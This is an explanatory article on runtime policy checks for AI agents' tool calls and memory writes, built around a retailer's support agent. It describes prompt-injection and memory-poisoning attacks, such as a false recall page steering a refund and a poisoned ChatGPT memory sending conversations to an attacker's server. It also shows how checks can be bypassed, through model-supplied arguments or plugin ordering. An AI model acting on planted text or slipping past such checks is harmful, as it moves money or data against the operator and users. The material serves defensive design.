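# Policy checks on AI agents' tool calls and memory writes: how they work and what they guarantee

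## Agents, tools, memory and the parties an agent answers to

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop where it can call software tools and see their results. Some tools send messages or move money. Others write to a memory that the model will read in later sessions. A policy check is a step outside the model that compares each requested call with a set of rules and allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person's approval. Organisations that deploy agents use these checks to limit what an agent can do and to keep part of its memory under their control, so that neither the people who talk to the agent nor the agent itself can rewrite that part.

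Suppose a retailer runs a support agent for 10,000 customers, two of them named Ana and Ben. The retailer keeps its refund rules in a file, /policies/refunds.md, which allows refunds of up to $200 without review. Each customer has a memory folder, where the agent notes details such as a delivery address or an earlier complaint. The agent also has a shared notes folder for what it has learned that might help with any customer. It has tools to read and write files, send email and issue refunds, and it reads suppliers' web pages and emails when a question depends on product details.

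### The agent loop

Suppose Ana writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken. The runtime, also called the harness, is the ordinary software around the model. It sends the model her message, the retailer's instructions and a list of available tools. The model may answer Ana in plain text, or it may emit a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments. Here, the first call is to read the refund file. The runtime parses the request, runs the function, adds the output to the conversation as text and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model may then request a second call, to refund the $60. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer that contains no tool call.

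Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this cycle in five steps and states, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes essentially the same cycle. In OpenAI's version, a call consists of a function name and arguments in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and an identifier links each result to the call that produced it. The result is typically a string in a format the developer chooses.

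Only ordinary software runs between the request and its execution, and a policy check belongs there. If the model requests a $5,000 refund, no money moves unless the runtime carries out the request. The sentence about $200 in the refund file is text for the model to read and can't block a refund by itself. For that, the runtime has to compare the amount with a limit.

The runtime can also fill in some of a call's arguments, which prevents the model from getting them wrong or being manipulated into changing them. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model supply arguments that the application already knows. In its example, the developer's code passes the order number to a refund function, so the model doesn't have to. The retailer could likewise take the customer's identity from Ana's login.

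Calls to some tools do not pass through the operator's software in this way. Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and code execution on its own servers, and the work is usually complete by the time the application receives the response. The retailer can leave these tools switched off, but a check in its own runtime comes too late to stop a particular search.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

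Every tool result comes back as text, so it joins the other text the model reads. The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). Software converts the messages into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before the model receives them. The refund rules, Ana's complaint and a supplier's web page therefore reach the model in a single sequence, which also includes any markers that separate them. Training can teach a model to give weight to those markers, but nothing outside the model enforces them.

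Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the flaw to how developers build applications. They join their own instructions to untrusted content in one prompt, then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary had separated the two. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that the system will later process. For example, the post describes a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text addressed to the recruiter's screening model.

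The title refers to an older attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a command. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command and the input separate so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. David C argues that a language model can't be protected in the same way, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and that there may never be a full fix.

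That judgement applies to current models. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether anyone could build a model that provably keeps instructions and data apart. Developers train models to rank text by its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* assigns tool messages and quoted text to a level called "No Authority", so that the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them. Anthropic, in its account of the character and conduct it wants from Claude, asks the model to treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool results as information. These are training aims, and OpenAI cautions that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. Christodorescu and colleagues class the trained separation of instructions from data as a best-effort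 heuristic, which attackers have bypassed both with and without access to a model's internals.

A stricter rule that made an agent ignore every instruction in the material it read would leave it of little use, since agents often have to learn how a service works from its documentation or follow links from one page to the next. Even an agent that never obeyed a planted instruction could still be influenced by what it read. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that if a model is to act on data, its output, including the arguments of its tool calls, must reflect that data. Suppose a supplier's page falsely states that the maker has recalled a product and that buyers are due $190 each. The agent may pay Ana $190 because of that page without having followed any instruction in it.

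Injected content is text that comes from a party without permissions and that the model treats as an instruction or as trusted fact. A model is steered when such text changes its choice of tool calls or their arguments. A policy check is a deterministic safeguard, meaning ordinary code that constrains what the system can do. David C recommends that designers put their effort into such safeguards rather than just trying to keep malicious text away from the model.

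### What outlasts a session

The session context is everything in Ana's current conversation, including the pages and files the agent has opened. A new session starts without it unless some software has saved it. A memory store is storage that outlasts the session, and the runtime later supplies its content to the model. LangChain's *Memory* describes a design for its agent-building framework in which memory consists of files. The agent can load them into its opening instructions at the start of a conversation or read them on demand, and it updates them with an ordinary file-editing tool. A longer context window does not replace a memory store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer window improves recall within a session, but its contents do not automatically carry over to future ones.

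LangChain sorts long-term memory by what it holds. Semantic memory holds facts and preferences, such as Ana's wish to hear by email. Episodic memory records past tasks, such as the steps the agent took, in order, to deal with Ben's lost parcel, and the outcome. Procedural memory holds reusable instructions, often called skills, such as the steps for handling a damage claim. All three can be plain text in the same folder, and a tool that writes files need not distinguish them. A false fact distorts the decisions that depend on it, whereas the agent may repeat a bad procedure each time a similar task comes up. Lin and colleagues note that a system may compile a skill from the records of several earlier runs, which can make its origin hard to trace.

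Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful content into an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a real case in the ChatGPT app for macOS. Text in an untrusted document or website led the app to save malicious instructions in its memory, and from then on the app kept sending the user's conversations to a server the attacker controlled. The fix they report limits the channel through which the data left by restricting which addresses ChatGPT will connect to. They would also control the memory write itself, by sanitising what enters memory or at least having a person approve it.

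Without memory, a line planted on a web page can affect an agent only in sessions where the agent opens that page. Once the agent has stored the line, it can return in later sessions, even after the page has changed or disappeared. Lin and colleagues describe how an agent summarises a manipulated page into a memory entry, then retrieves that entry days or weeks later during another task, where it influences which tools the agent calls. The delay makes the attack hard to spot, because a detector that examines one turn at a time never examines the memory write and the resulting harm together.

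Bad entries also affect later ones, because agents can see old memories when they write new ones. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which an agent distilled new skills from its own past work over several rounds. Deleting the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also deleting every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. The survey also covers LinEra, a system that records every source the model could see when it wrote a memory and erases the memory if any of those sources is deleted. On ten test conversations, deleting 1% of the conversational turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it had processed four turns at a time. These figures are best read as upper estimates of how far a bad passage's influence spreads, because a source the model could see may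 have contributed nothing to the memory.

The number of people a poisoned entry can affect depends on where it is stored. A false line in Ana's folder affects only her, but the same line in the shared notes can turn up in a conversation with any of the 10,000 customers. In /policies/refunds.md it would also reach all of them, and the model would treat it as the retailer's own rule. LangChain warns of this risk wherever one user can write what another user's agent reads. It recommends separate memory for each user by default, and its documentation includes an example much like the retailer's setup, with a policy folder for the whole organisation beside each user's own files. It advises making the policy folder read-only. The operator has to configure this because the framework lets the agent both read and write memory by default.

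### Who holds permissions

Anthropic uses the word "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. In a policy check, the term has a narrower meaning. A principal is a party whose identity the system has established and to whom it gives permissions. The operator is the organisation or developer that configures and deploys the agent, here the retailer. OpenAI's documents call this party the developer. A user is a person who talks to the deployed agent, such as Ana or Ben. Anthropic notes that these are roles in a conversation, so a programmer who builds an agent for private use is both operator and user. Both companies rank themselves above the operator in whose instructions their models should follow, but that ranking does not determine who may edit the retailer's files.

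The role labels in a conversation are poor evidence of identity. OpenAI's *Model Spec* assigns the user role to what end users type, but also uses it as "a catch-all" for other data meant for the model. Developers can also submit assistant messages that no model produced. In Anthropic's documented tool loop, the application returns tool results inside a user message, so a supplier's web page can reach the model under the same label as Ana's own words. To verify that a request comes from Ana's session, the runtime has to rely on her login.

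The agent acts with permissions that come from the operator or the user, and deciding which of the two should count for a given call is a separate problem. Everyone else whose text the agent reads is a third party and holds no permissions. Anthropic includes in this group other people in the conversation, other AI agents, and the content of documents and tool results, and it separates whose interests Claude should consider from whose instructions it should follow. A supplier, for example, may be an honest firm with a long-standing contract and still have no say over refunds. The channel matters as much as the person, so an unauthenticated email signed with Ana's name counts as third-party text because the runtime cannot verify that she sent it. A principal's permissions are also limited. Ben is a principal, but he has no permission to touch Ana's folder.

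The retailer therefore has to decide who may change what the agent will later read. It wants to be the only party that can alter /policies/refunds.md, and it wants Ana's sessions to write to Ana's folder and never to Ben's. The shared notes are harder to protect because they are useful only if the agent can add to them from many sessions, which also makes them a target. The retailer also has to consider what happens if the model is steered. The false recall notice leads the real agent to make a well-formed refund request in Ana's real session for $190, which is under the limit.

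## How a runtime checks a tool call against a policy

The component that receives the request determines whether the $190 refund for the false recall goes through. In 1972, James Anderson specified such a component, the reference monitor, in a planning study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor stands between programs and the resources they use, and allows or denies each access. Anderson required that every access go through the monitor, that no program be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test in full.

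An agent's policy check can serve as such a monitor. If none of the agent's tools can edit the check or its rules, the model can influence it only through the content of the request. A second language model used as the check would fail the size requirement, because nobody knows how to analyse one fully. Complete mediation, the requirement that every access go through the monitor, depends on how the operator connects the tools, because a check in a gateway covers only the calls that pass through it.

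Some guards borrow the idea of a reference monitor without meeting its specification. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes its verifier as inspired by the reference monitor, but the tested version only advises. It removes the first unauthorised write after a user's message and tells the agent which step it skipped. It then stops intervening until the user's next message, so if the agent ignores the advice and repeats the call, the call goes through.

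Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, divide the monitor into two parts, as access-control systems commonly do. An enforcement point intercepts the call and a decision point evaluates it. The decision is a function of four inputs:

decision(principal, action, resource, context) → allow, refuse or hold

For Ana's refund, the principal is her logged-in session and the action is the refund function. The resource is whatever the call acts on, and the context holds everything else, including the amount and the time. The agent runtime in *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) uses the same three outcomes. Sigdel and Baral add a fourth, in which the enforcement point changes the call before running it, for example by cleaning up an argument. When their system refuses a call, it also returns a reason and a hint so that the caller can try something that is allowed.

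### A refund under Amazon's AgentCore Policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a check of this kind, which became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway sits between the agent and its remote tools. Once the operator attaches a policy to the gateway, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. Operators write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorisation.

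A Cedar rule has three parts, which AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets out. The effect is either permit or forbid. The scope names the principal, action and resource. The condition can refer to the tool's arguments and to facts in the user's login token. With the retailer's $200 limit, a refund rule might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund",
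  resource
)
when { context.input.refundAmount <= 200 };
```

The rule covers any logged-in user. In AgentCore the resource is the gateway, not the order or the bank account, so facts about those must be supplied in the context. Suppose the retailer adds a second rule that forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, an example taken from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*.

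Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. It denies all other requests, including those that match no rule.

| Request | Permit, up to $200 | Forbid, over 90 days | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150, order 30 days old | matches | no match | allow |
| $600, order 30 days old | no match | no match | deny, because nothing permits it |
| $150, order 120 days old | matches | matches | deny, because forbid overrides permit |

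The gateway refuses a $600 refund because no rule allows it, even though neither rule prohibits it. It would also refuse calls to a gift-card tool if the retailer had forgotten to write a rule allowing them. The retailer's refund file, however, allows refunds of up to $200 "without review", which implies that a person should review the $600 request. Cedar returns only allow or deny, so the retailer has to build a separate way to hold the request, perhaps another tool that files refunds for review.

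The order of the rules doesn't matter, because the decision depends only on whether any forbid rule matches and whether any permit rule does. Adding a forbid rule can therefore only reduce what the agent may do. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proves a similar property, under five assumptions, for a tool boundary that uses Cedar and also sets limits. The boundary combines limits through operations that give the same result in any order, such as taking the smaller of two caps or the overlap of two lists of permitted values. Rules that rewrite text can give different results in different orders, so the system puts them into a standard form and runs them in a fixed sequence.

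Cedar has no loops and keeps no state. Evaluation therefore always finishes, usually in time proportional to the size of the input, and identical requests always get the same answer. But Cedar can't add up amounts across calls, so four refunds of $150 on the same order would each pass, for a total of $600. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a second language, Dogwood, whose rules can depend on earlier events in a session and could keep a running total under a budget.

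AgentCore also applies the policy before the model calls any tool. When the agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out those the policy would deny whatever the arguments. The refund tool stays on Ana's list because the policy permits small refunds. A tool for editing the refund rules would be left off if no rule permitted her to use it. This keeps the agent from attempting some calls that would be refused, but the protection still comes from the gateway checking every call it receives.

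### Facts the model cannot alter and arguments it supplies

One of AWS's sample rules gives a bulk discount to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token, a small file of statements about the user, called claims. The login service signs the token, and changing a claim without the signing key invalidates the signature, so nothing the model writes can change Ana's tier from gold to platinum. But the model does write the number of items, which is an argument in the tool call.

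A rule can limit the value of an argument. The $200 cap holds whether the model made an arithmetic mistake, misread Ana's message or followed an attacker's instruction. But the rule can't establish that the kettle arrived broken or that the retailer owes her anything, so the $190 refund for the imaginary recall passes the check.

The 90-day rule in AWS's example relies on an order date that the model supplies as one of the tool's arguments. If a steered model gives last week's date for an order more than 90 days old, the forbid rule doesn't match and the refund goes through, unless the refund tool looks up the date itself. The retailer can close this gap by having its own software fetch the date from the order database.

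*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) builds this separation into a system that turns written policies into checks. The system records as facts only fields from real tool results and the user's own messages. It never records the agent's claims as facts, so a planted statement that the user has approved a transfer has no effect. The system does trust the fields in tool results, and Yu and colleagues' test attacks did not try to falsify them.

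A policy can also rely on a model's judgement of a call. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a model rates each call on properties such as whether its arguments fit the user's request, and fixed rules act on the ratings. In one example, a user asks a banking agent to refund a friend who overpaid for dinner. A transfer to the friend passes, while one to an attacker's account fails because its arguments don't fit the request. The operator doesn't have to list every acceptable recipient in advance, but the protection depends on the ratings being accurate.

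Sigdel and Baral measured how much rules about arguments add to simpler checks. They replayed recorded tool calls without a language model, turned 20% of the eligible calls into unsafe or invalid ones, and compared five levels of strictness over 225 runs. Neither checking data types nor allowing or denying whole tools stopped any of the injected violations. Limits on arguments and on the number of calls stopped 59.7%, and adding approvals and redaction raised this to 68.1%. Task success fell from 35.6% to 13.3% with the limits, and to 6.7% with approvals and redaction added. Because these were simulated workflows with deliberate faults, the size of that fall is a poor guide to real agents. The result for whole-tool rules is easier to generalise, since a retailer's valid and invalid refunds go through the same tool.

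### Rule order and defaults

Many policy engines read their rules from the top and stop at the first match. Suppose the retailer's list has two rules:

1. Allow refunds of up to $200.
2. Deny refunds on orders more than 90 days old.

A $150 refund on a 120-day-old order matches rule 1. The engine allows it without checking rule 2, so rule 2 never blocks a refund of $200 or less. If the retailer swaps the two rules, the engine refuses the same request. Cedar refuses it whichever rule comes first.

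Engines of this type also need a default for calls that match no rule. Agentao, the runtime that Jin and colleagues built for agents on a user's own machine, first refuses calls that fail its built-in safety checks, calls that would change something in read-only mode, and calls ruled out for the current run. These refusals come first so that a broad allow rule can't override them. The runtime then applies the first matching rule from the host application or, if there is none, from the active permission mode. If no rule matches, it asks for confirmation when the tool's description requires it, and otherwise allows the call. So if a developer forgets to mark a new tool as needing confirmation, any call to it that passes the initial checks and matches no rule will run without confirmation.

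An allow-by-default rule can be fairly safe when other checks limit what it can allow. *Route Before Response* (2026) describes a customer-service system whose last rule has no conditions and returns allow, so that every decision has a reason in the log. The rule applies only to a fixed catalogue of actions. If an action needs an object, such as an order, the software also checks that the object is registered and of the right type.

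Priorities can also let an allow rule override a deny rule. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), the rule with the higher priority wins, and deny beats allow if their priorities are equal. An organisation may want this so that it can make exceptions to a general ban. In Cedar, the policy author writes the exception into the forbid rule, in an "unless" clause. AWS points out that this clause only switches off the prohibition, so a permit rule must still allow the call.

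The same problem can arise between whole checks. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) examined DeepSeek Harness, a runtime in which one plugin applied a policy and another asked a person for approval. The configuration listed the policy plugin first, but the harness ran plugins in the order they registered, and the approval plugin registered first in all 24 recorded starts. When the researchers arranged for the policy plugin to run first, it evaluated every edit in the test. They then used a documented switch that reapplied the plugin, which moved it to the back of the order. After that, it evaluated no edits, and an edit that the policy prohibited went ahead once the operator approved it. The final settings were the same whether or not the policy check still ran, so an operator who inspected only the settings would have missed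 the fault.

### Progent: a policy for each task

A fixed refund limit suits a support agent that does much the same work all day, but a personal assistant may need to send email for one task and not for the next. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) handles this by having a language model write a new policy for each task, which ordinary code then enforces.

Progent's rules resemble Cedar's. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. The code checks forbid rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. The model writes the first policy from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. That policy is sometimes too narrow, for instance when the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email and the list includes posting to Slack. The model can then propose an update, but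 it may be reading an attacker's text when it does.

When a policy is updated, Progent compares the old and new versions using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold at once. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed, Progent applies it automatically. Any other update counts as an expansion and needs approval. The set of allowed calls therefore can't grow without approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, and it holds whether or not the first policy was a good one.

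An operator can place a fixed generic policy ahead of the task policy, and the task policy cannot allow anything the generic policy forbids. Shi and colleagues' algorithm passes any call that matches no generic rule to the task policy, which may allow it. The algorithm therefore does not guarantee their claim that the two policies together allow only calls that the generic policy allows.

Progent's main test was AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office software while some tool results contain planted instructions. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy writer. Progent approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed their own tasks about as often as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success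 rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and hand-written rules reduced the rate to zero.

Automatic approval also turns off the confinement guarantee, so the 1.0% attack success rate mostly reflects how well GPT-4o writes policies. The rate was 2.5% with the first policy frozen. It was zero with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion, which is unsurprising because the experiment assumed the reviewer would reject a malicious address. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a real reviewer would get few requests. Attacks aimed at the policy writer raised the success rate only slightly. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because no rule about permitted calls could distinguish that booking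 from the intended one.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that planted text might lead the update step to loosen those policies. The second objection seems to concern an earlier version without the solver check, but it still applies wherever an operator approves policy expansions automatically.

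Yu and colleagues later ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with a smaller open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, as both agent and policy writer. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and success on harmless tasks fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Twelve of the sixteen successful attacks occurred in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. A policy written from that request couldn't specify the recipient's account, so the check allowed the attacker's account number. Yu and colleagues have a competing system and tested only one suite with one model, but their explanation doesn't depend on which model writes the policy.

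These figures also depend on how often the agent falls for an attack. *Bounded Agents* (2026) removes that dependence when testing its own enforcement layer. Its test software inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker fully controlled the model.

### Whether a policy matches its author's intention

Shi and colleagues use a solver to compare two versions of a policy, and AWS offers operators a similar comparison. The tool Cedar Analysis translates rules into mathematical formulas and checks for several kinds of mistakes.

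Some rules can never apply. In an example from AWS, a refund rule requires customers to be both gold and platinum because its author wrote "and" instead of "or". Other rules always apply, such as a discount for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100. Two rules can also conflict. If one permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold or platinum customers, the second blocks every refund the first permits.

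Comparing policy versions catches changes that are easy to misread. In AWS's example, a rule permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An edit then limits the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new policy looks stricter because it adds a condition, but the exception now covers fewer orders, so an order for 73 limited-edition items gets the discount. Cedar Analysis reports that the new policy is more permissive.

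These checks can't establish whether the rules match what the operator wanted. For example, AWS's documentation states the requirement that refunds are "limited to $500 or less" but gives a rule that permits amounts below $500. A refund of exactly $500 meets the requirement but fails the rule. Cedar Analysis would not flag the rule, because it is consistent and neither always true nor always false. To detect the mismatch, it would also need the English requirement, which someone would have to translate correctly.

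AWS can use a language model to draft Cedar rules from an administrator's English description. Software then confirms that the tools and arguments in the draft exist, and Cedar Analysis looks for logical errors, which go back to the model for correction. AWS says this loop makes the drafts significantly more accurate but gives no figures.

### NOMOS: compiling a written policy

Yu and colleagues report figures for NOMOS, which translates a policy document into a fixed set of checks. NOMOS splits the document into clauses and asks a language model five times for candidate rules. The model can choose conditions only from a list that people have prepared for each domain. Ordinary code then checks each candidate against the tool definitions, and NOMOS keeps the candidates that win a majority vote.

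Yu and colleagues tested it on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service under written company policies. In the retail policy, the instruction to authenticate the customer first became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. In the airline policy, a requirement for customer confirmation was attached to eight tools that only look things up or calculate, so checking a flight's status would have needed approval. Structural faults like these affected 36.7% of the airline candidates and 13.2% of the retail ones. With all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

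Some rules are structurally sound but wrong. For a third domain, telecoms, the policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before asking for payment. The model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. NOMOS caught the error by replaying old conversations, where the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in tasks that the agent had completed successfully. Replay requires such records, and it may barely test a rule that rarely applies.

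With the compiled rules in place, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Yu and colleagues measured this with a separate, hand-written set of rules. If a single "yes" from the customer counts as confirming several announced changes, the share fell from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the retailer. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes as before, but its task success on single attempts rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, a gain within the margin of error. Its rate of success on two to four attempts in a row rose more clearly. Success in retail barely changed.

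The hand-written rules shared at least one mistake with the compiled ones. The airline's policy says basic-economy flights can't be modified, but it allows a change of cabin on the same flights. Both sets of rules blocked these cabin changes, so the refusals counted as correct. Yu and colleagues found the error only when they had another model judge a sample of refusals and then checked its verdicts against the records. The measured violation rates also exclude violations of any clause that the hand-written rules omit.

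AgentDojo has no written policies, so the team wrote one for each of its four suites. On the banking suite, no attack reached its goal in 288 trials. In 8 of them, the planted text still led the agent to send money to someone already in the account's payment history, which the policy permitted. Success on harmless banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Success fell much more where users ask the agent to act on names or addresses it finds while reading. On the Slack suite, attacks ran in 15 of 105 trials before one repair to the rules. After the repair, none ran, but success on harmless tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

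### The cost and accuracy of asking a model instead

A language model can read the whole conversation before deciding whether to allow a tool call, and the operator doesn't have to reduce the policy to a list of conditions. Yu and colleagues built a checker of this type, modelled on PolicyGuard, and compared it with NOMOS on the airline tasks. The model-based checker made 347 model calls over 250 simulated conversations and raised the average conversation time from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds, whereas NOMOS took about three microseconds per decision.

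The two were close in accuracy. The agent completed 47.2% of tasks with the model-based checker and 47.6% with NOMOS. It completed 38.0% of tasks in all five attempts with the checker and 32.0% with NOMOS, but 50 tasks are too few to confirm that difference. When the team switched to a model that ran on its own hardware, the checker's figure dropped to 16.0%. An operator who uses a model as the check therefore has to retest it whenever the model changes.

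Kang and colleagues report a result less favourable to fixed code. On the same airline tasks, with GPT 5.4 as the agent, they tested ToolGuard, which also compiles a policy into code. ToolGuard raised the agent's success from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks where it should refuse, but lowered it from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks that required a permitted change. PolicyGuard, with GPT 5.4 as the checker, scored 100% and 44.2% respectively. ToolGuard and NOMOS produce different rules from the same kind of document, so the quality of the translation may explain more of the gap than the choice between code and a model.

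Both kinds of checker work poorly when a policy prescribes a sequence of steps. Kang and colleagues found such procedures in 54% of the telecoms policy's requirements, compared with under 5% for the airline and retail policies. A telecoms agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and confirm the result before it makes any change, so a check that runs only when the agent attempts the change is too late to correct a missed step. PolicyGuard raised the share of telecoms tasks that the agent completed four times out of four from 19.3% to only 20.2%. PolicyGuide, which tracks the agent's place in the procedure from one message to the next, reached 61.4%, although the agent can ignore its advice.

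## Whose authority a tool call carries

To enforce a rule that lets customers see only their own orders, the runtime must establish which customer is asking. A principal must have both permissions and an identity that the system has established outside the conversation. A supplier with a verified email address isn't a principal if it has no permissions. An existing customer like Ana isn't a principal until she logs in.

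The role tag on a message doesn't provide that identity, because Ana's and Ben's messages are both tagged "user". According to OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the application always sets this tag and the model never does, so a model can't give its own text more authority. But the tag is only as reliable as the application's code. OpenAI also notes that a model called through its API can't detect whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

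Suppose Ana is logged in to a customer account with a $200 limit. She types that she is the store manager and asks for a $600 refund without review. The model may treat her claim as true and request the refund, but the check evaluates the call with Ana the customer as principal and refuses it. It would refuse even if Ana did manage a store, because she would have to log in with her staff account to use a manager's permissions.

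Suppose the real manager writes in the shared notes that Ana may have $600. The manager is a principal when she logs in, but she hasn't made any request in Ana's session. The agent has only read a sentence that anyone with write access to the folder could have put there. To raise Ana's limit, the manager has to change the permission in a system that checks her login.

A user can also tell an agent to follow a document. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to carry out the security procedures on a company wiki page that an attacker has altered. OpenAI wants the model to question the suspicious steps. A policy check treats any resulting call as the user's, applies the user's limits to it, and gives the page's author no permissions.

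### How identity reaches the check

Ana's identity reaches the check without passing through the model. When she logs in, the login service issues a signed token. The retailer's application verifies the signature and opens a session, which the runtime records as belonging to her account. When the model makes a tool call, the runtime looks up the session and attaches Ana's account to the request as the principal. The call contains only a function name and arguments, so the model has no field in which to name someone else.

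In an example in LangChain's *Permissions*, the server's record of the logged-in user determines the memory folder, and the organisation's identifier determines the policy folder. The model supplies neither the user's identity nor the organisation's identifier.

An application loses this protection if it writes Ana's customer number into the prompt and lets the model copy it into each call, because the number is then an ordinary argument.

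The record of who asked must also survive when the runtime shortens a long conversation to save space or the agent retries a failed step. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that the runtime record the responsible principal and any approval for each action in a store the agent can't modify. An auditor could then establish on whose behalf the agent issued a refund, even if the relevant messages are no longer in the prompt. A nightly job that tidies the shared notes also needs a principal, which is the operator because no user requested the job.

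### Hardy's confused deputy

Knowing that Ana is asking doesn't settle whose permissions the agent should use to answer her. The classic account of this problem, *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there named STAT, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files in SYSX. The directory also held BILL, the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose BILL. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

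Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources. The user gave it authority by running it, and Tymshare had given it authority over SYSX. The compiler was meant to use Tymshare's authority for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but it could not specify which authority to use when opening a file.

Checking file names in the compiler wouldn't have solved the problem. Some users might have legitimate access to files in SYSX, so banning the whole directory would block proper requests. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever someone added another. Tymshare instead added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. The request to open BILL would fail if the compiler chose the user's authority. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and permissions also applied to things other than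 files.

Hardy's preferred solution was capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorise its use. The compiler would hold one for STAT, and the user would hand it another for the output file. A user with no capability for BILL would have none to hand over, and couldn't trick the compiler into writing to BILL by giving its name.

### Ana asks for Ben's order history

The retailer's agent can become a confused deputy in the same way. Suppose its order tool takes a customer's name and connects to the database through the retailer's own account, which can read the orders of all 10,000 customers. If Ana asks for Ben's order history and the agent passes his name to the tool, the database returns his orders because the call carries the retailer's authority rather than hers. Unlike the compiler, the model might recognise the problem and decline, but nothing stops the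 call if it doesn't.

The retailer can authorize the agent's calls in one of three ways. If the agent uses a single service account, a login that belongs to the software rather than to a person, it may make any call the retailer permits the agent to make (the set O). If it acts with the logged-in user's permissions, it may make any call the retailer permits that user to make (the set U). In the third arrangement, it may make only the calls that are in both sets (O ∩ U).

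| Call in Ana's session | Service account (O) | User's permissions (U) | Intersection (O ∩ U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Ben's orders | allow | refuse | refuse |
| Read Ana's orders | allow | allow | allow |
| Close Ana's account | refuse | allow | refuse |
| Write to the shared notes | allow | refuse | refuse |

The service account lets Ana read Ben's orders because the check covers only the agent's permissions. Using Ana's permissions prevents this, but it also lets the agent do everything Ana can do on the website, including closing her account. The retailer may not want a model to close an account because it misunderstood a complaint. The intersection, which allows only what both Ana and the agent may do, prevents both problems.

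To apply the intersection, the check should use the order database to determine who owns the orders. If it accepted model output that listed Ana as the owner of Ben's orders, the restriction would be useless. Ana's assurance that Ben doesn't mind isn't enough either. Ben can give her access by logging in and sharing his order history with her, which changes her permissions.

A safer tool would follow Hardy's approach and take no customer name. The runtime would give the tool a reference to the orders of whoever had logged in, so a request in Ana's session couldn't refer to Ben's orders.

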